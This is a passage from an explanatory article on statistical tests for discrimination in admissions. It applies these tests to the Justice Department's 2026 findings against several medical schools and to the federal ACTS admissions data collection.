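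Simoiu and her coauthors had a similar problem, since each group supplies two facts but has three unknowns: the middle of its distribution, its spread and its cutoff. They studied 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, where officers decide whether to search a driver and the outcome is whether the search finds contraband. They assumed that each group's distribution in each town combines a group effect and a town effect, so that the 100 departments together supply enough information. They estimated that officers searched white drivers once the chance of finding contraband reached about 15 percent, and Black and Hispanic drivers once it reached about half that or less. A 2018 version of the method by Emma Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel runs much faster, so it is practical on larger data sets.

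In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Johann Gaebler and Goel (2025) dropped the assumption of bell curves. They assume only that the ratio of one group's applicants to the other's moves in a single direction as quality rises, as it does in the running example, where B's applicants become steadily scarcer relative to A's at higher scores. They prove that, under this assumption, the benchmark test and the outcome test can't both be wrong. So if the college admits B's applicants at a higher rate and those it admits are also weaker, it must have set a lower cutoff for B.

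This test is often inconclusive. In the running example, B's admission rate exceeds A's only if B's cutoff is more than 0.5 below A's. A college that set cutoffs of 1.14 for A and 0.80 for B would still admit a smaller share of B than of A, so the two tests would disagree and the auditor could draw no conclusion.

### The Justice Department's findings in 2026

In May 2026 the Justice Department began accusing professional schools of still preferring Black and Hispanic applicants after the Supreme Court ruled against such preferences. Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026) listed five medical schools and one law school by the end of August, and had added UC San Francisco by late September. The department also opened 15 more investigations of medical schools in June.

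The Justice Department sent its findings as letters to the schools' lawyers. The letter about Yale is *United States' April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026). UC Davis received *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026) in June, and UC San Diego received a letter with the same title in July. The table gives MCAT scores for admitted students, as medians for Yale and San Diego and averages for Davis.

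| Medical school | Black and white admits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Admission rates, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 517, 523 | 517, 523 | 518, 524 | Not given by race |
| UC Davis | 506, 515 | 507, 513 | 510, 514 | 8.0% Black and Hispanic, 1.4% white |
| UC San Diego | 514, 518 | 512, 518 | 510, 516 | 5.3% Black, 2.1% white |

Fortune (2026) reports that the department cited average grades of 3.72 for Black students admitted to UCLA in 2024, 3.83 for white students and 3.84 for Asian American students.

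At Davis, the Justice Department adds that about 93 percent of admitted white and Asian students scored at or above the median admitted Black student. Its press release instead compares white and "certain Asian" admits with the average Black admit. The letter also says Black and Hispanic admission rates were two to nine times those of white and Asian applicants, while the press release says up to six times.

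#### What could produce these figures

No common score cutoff could have produced the 93 percent. But nobody claims that these schools admit by MCAT score alone, so it is more useful to compare them with a school that gives the test little weight.

In Puelz's data, about 84 percent of the white and Asian applicants to Texas Tech's medical school ranked above the median Black applicant on his index, which corresponds to a gap of one standard deviation. The table assumes the same gap between A and B and a school that admits 5 percent of A. It also assumes that whatever else the school considers is unrelated to scores and equally common in both groups.

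| How the school selects | B's admission rate divided by A's | Gap between admitted averages (standard deviations) | Admitted A students at or above the B median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, one cutoff | 0.08 | 0.1 | 61% |
| Score counts for half, one cutoff | 0.19 | 0.6 | 77% |
| Score ignored | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Score counts for half, lower cutoff for B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Score counts for half, much lower cutoff for B | 2.5 | 1.3 | 96% |

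A large gap between groups' average scores among admitted students is weak evidence that the groups faced different cutoffs, although the department leads with it in every letter. The more a school looks beyond the test, the more its admitted students resemble its applicants, including in the score gap between groups. Judging by the MCAT percentiles in the letters, the Black–white gaps at Davis and San Diego are between 0.4 and 0.9 standard deviations, which a single standard could produce.

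The admission rates are much stronger evidence. As long as the other qualities are equally common in both groups, no single standard can admit B's applicants more often than A's, or raise the last column above 84 percent. At San Diego, Black applicants got in about 2.5 times as often as white ones, and at Davis in 2024 the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants was 5.7 times the white rate, while the admitted students' scores were lower. If we take the MCAT as the measure of quality, Gaebler and Goel's condition for a verdict is met. So these schools valued something besides scores that Black and Hispanic applicants had more often, which could be race or something correlated with it.

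#### Disadvantage or race at UC Davis

Davis is open about one such factor, its "Davis Scale," which scores applicants on eight signs of disadvantage, such as family income and parents' education. The school considers the result alongside grades and MCAT scores. The department calls the scale a proxy for race and quotes the admissions dean, Mark Henderson, as saying of this use of class, "that's how we skirted the issue."

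The letter reproduces a simulation by Henderson and his colleagues that used applicants from 2011 to 2013. Underrepresented minorities were 22 percent of the applicants. If the school had admitted the top 5 percent by grades and MCAT alone, they would have been 10.7 percent of the class. Adjusting for disadvantage raised their share to 15.3 percent. Doubling the adjustment raised it to 22.7 percent, close to their share of applicants, which means selection rates were about equal.

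Equal rates are still far from a ratio of 5.7. The letter's breakdown of the same applicants gives a rough ceiling on the ratio that a preference for disadvantaged applicants could produce. Families earning under $50,000 accounted for 27.1 percent of minority applicants and 12.6 percent of the others. If Davis had admitted only applicants from these families, all at the same rate, the minority admission rate would have been about 2.2 times the rate for everyone else. The other seven signs of disadvantage give ratios between 2.0 and 2.7. Combining all eight signs can separate the groups somewhat better than any one of them, and the applicants of 2024 may differ from those of 2011. Even so, a preference for disadvantaged applicants probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

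Other legitimate factors might explain the differences. A state school may prefer state residents or people who want to practice in poor areas, and if white applicants apply from other states more often, that alone would lower their admission rate. The department says its analysis shows that the scale was "insufficient" to explain the school's diversity and that Davis therefore also used race directly. It mentions a regression but gives no estimates, so outsiders can't tell which factors the regression included. The useful comparison would be between applicants with the same scores, Davis Scale value and state of residence. The letter correctly says that the differences "cannot be explained by coincidence", but chance was never the likely alternative explanation.

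At Davis, the Black–white gap in admitted students' scores fell from 9 points in 2023 to 4 in 2025, a change the letter does not discuss.

#### Written cutoffs at UC San Diego

The department's case against San Diego relies less on statistics, because the school wrote its cutoffs down. Before the 2023 ruling, the school sorted applicants into groups for screening. Applicants who belonged to an underrepresented minority or came from a disadvantaged background could enter the middle group with an MCAT score at the 50th percentile and a 3.10 grade average. Others needed the 83rd percentile and a 3.50. Californians who fell short could still enter the lowest group, so race determined whether an applicant entered any group only for those from other states who were not disadvantaged and met only the lower cutoffs.

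After the ruling, the school applied the same minimums to everyone. Applicants needed an MCAT score of 517 for the top group, 512 for the middle group and 505 for the lowest, with corresponding minimum grades. Within each group, the school then separated applicants with a "hardship" from the rest. A reader rated applicants in batches of 30 and could guarantee interviews to eight people in a top-group batch, six in a middle-group batch and three in a lowest-group batch. If hardship applicants compete in their own batches, this works like the neighborhood tiers at Chicago's high schools.

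Two details in the letter matter more than the score tables. In a June 2023 email, the admissions director wrote that roughly 550 minority applicants would drop from the middle group to the lowest, and for that reason recommended deliberately selecting some people from the lowest group. And in the first two admissions cycles after the ruling, readers could see applicants' race while rating them. The email is evidence about why the school designed the new rule, and the second detail shows that readers could have used race directly, but neither shows that they did. San Diego's admission ratio of 2.5 is near the highest that a preference for disadvantaged applicants could produce with applicants like those at Davis.

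#### Odds at Yale

The department estimates that a Black applicant to Yale had "as much as 29 times higher odds" of an interview than an Asian applicant with similar credentials. If the Asian applicant's chance is 2.3 percent, 29 times the odds means a chance of about 40 percent, rather than the 67 percent that 29 times the chance would give. To produce a gap that large in the earlier example with essay ratings, B's ratings would have to average about 1.75 standard deviations higher.

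The department calls this analysis preliminary and doesn't show the model. "As much as" suggests that 29 is the largest of several estimates, and the largest estimate is often unreliable when it is based on few applicants.

A better argument in the Yale letter compares the school with itself over time. Yale had told the Supreme Court that it could not reach the diversity it needed without considering race. If it then stopped considering race, the scores of its admitted groups should have moved closer together, but the gap between the Black and white medians was 6 points in all three years. For this comparison, the auditor doesn't need to know everything Yale values, only that Yale's other criteria stayed the same. But each median may be based on a few dozen people, and Yale could have replaced a preference for race with one for disadvantage, as the department suspects. The comparison can't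 work at the University of California, where the ban on racial preferences is much older. Some of the other evidence is thin. For example, the department infers from a slide containing only the words "Admissions post-SCOTUS" that staff received spoken instructions to consider race.

#### What the universities answer

UC Davis (2026) strongly disagrees with the findings and describes its process as "rigorous, individualized, and merit-based". UCLA also calls its admissions merit-based and says it reviews each applicant comprehensively, according to Higher Ed Dive. San Diego didn't immediately reply to Higher Ed Dive, but it states on its website that race and ethnicity are not selection criteria. Yale told Higher Ed Dive it is confident in its process. These replies contain no figures, and the department says San Diego did not explain the score gaps when asked.

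A court may never examine the numbers. ABC News' *Yale faces backlash for talks with the Justice Department regarding its admissions* (2026) reports that Yale was negotiating a settlement by July. Jonathan Feingold, a law professor at Boston University, told the network that Yale doesn't "even come close" to breaking the law and that a trial would bring out all the facts. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has already settled a federal investigation, agreeing not to use race in admissions and keeping its federal funding, according to Law360's *UNC Settles Fed Probe Over Admissions, Antisemitism*.

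### A national collection of admissions data

The federal government is also trying to collect the data for such tests from colleges generally. In August 2025 the Trump administration called for more transparency in admissions, and the Education Department created the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) to collect seven years of figures on applicants, admitted students and enrolled students, broken down by race, sex, test scores and grades.

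Such tables would be much better than averages for admitted students because they include rejected applicants, but they would still mislead a careless reader. Suppose the college in the running example reports its admission rates by fifths of the score distribution. In the top fifth, it admits 71 percent of A's applicants and 65 percent of B's, although everyone faces the same cutoff, because A's applicants in that fifth have higher scores on average. An auditor who found equal rates there would have reason to suspect a slightly lower cutoff for B. Narrower score bands would reduce the problem but leave very few applicants in each band. The tables also can't show essays, interviews or recommendations.

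The first round of data has large gaps. For the Urban Institute and the Association for Institutional Research, Cook and Keller (2026, *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting*) surveyed the staff who had compiled the data. Alonso (2026, *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*) reports the results from 596 institutions.

| Finding | Share of institutions |
|---|---|
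| Had all seven years of undergraduate data | 17% |
| Had all seven years of graduate data | 15% |
| Found that unclear definitions made the work harder | 87% |
| Found it hard to fix errors that the reporting system flagged | 81% |

Records are more likely to be missing for some applicants and years than for others. Some institutions had not kept data on applicants who never enrolled, often because their own or their state's retention rules didn't require it. Without data on rejected applicants, an auditor can't calculate admission rates and can only compare the averages of those who got in. Older records are also harder to recover after changes of staff or software, and an auditor needs them to compare the same college before and after the 2023 ruling.

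If unclear definitions lead two colleges to count applicants or scores differently, a gap between their figures may reflect only that difference. The Education Department skipped the expert panel that normally reviews new data collections before they start. Newsday (2026) reports that 17 Democratic state attorneys general sued in March to block the requirement.
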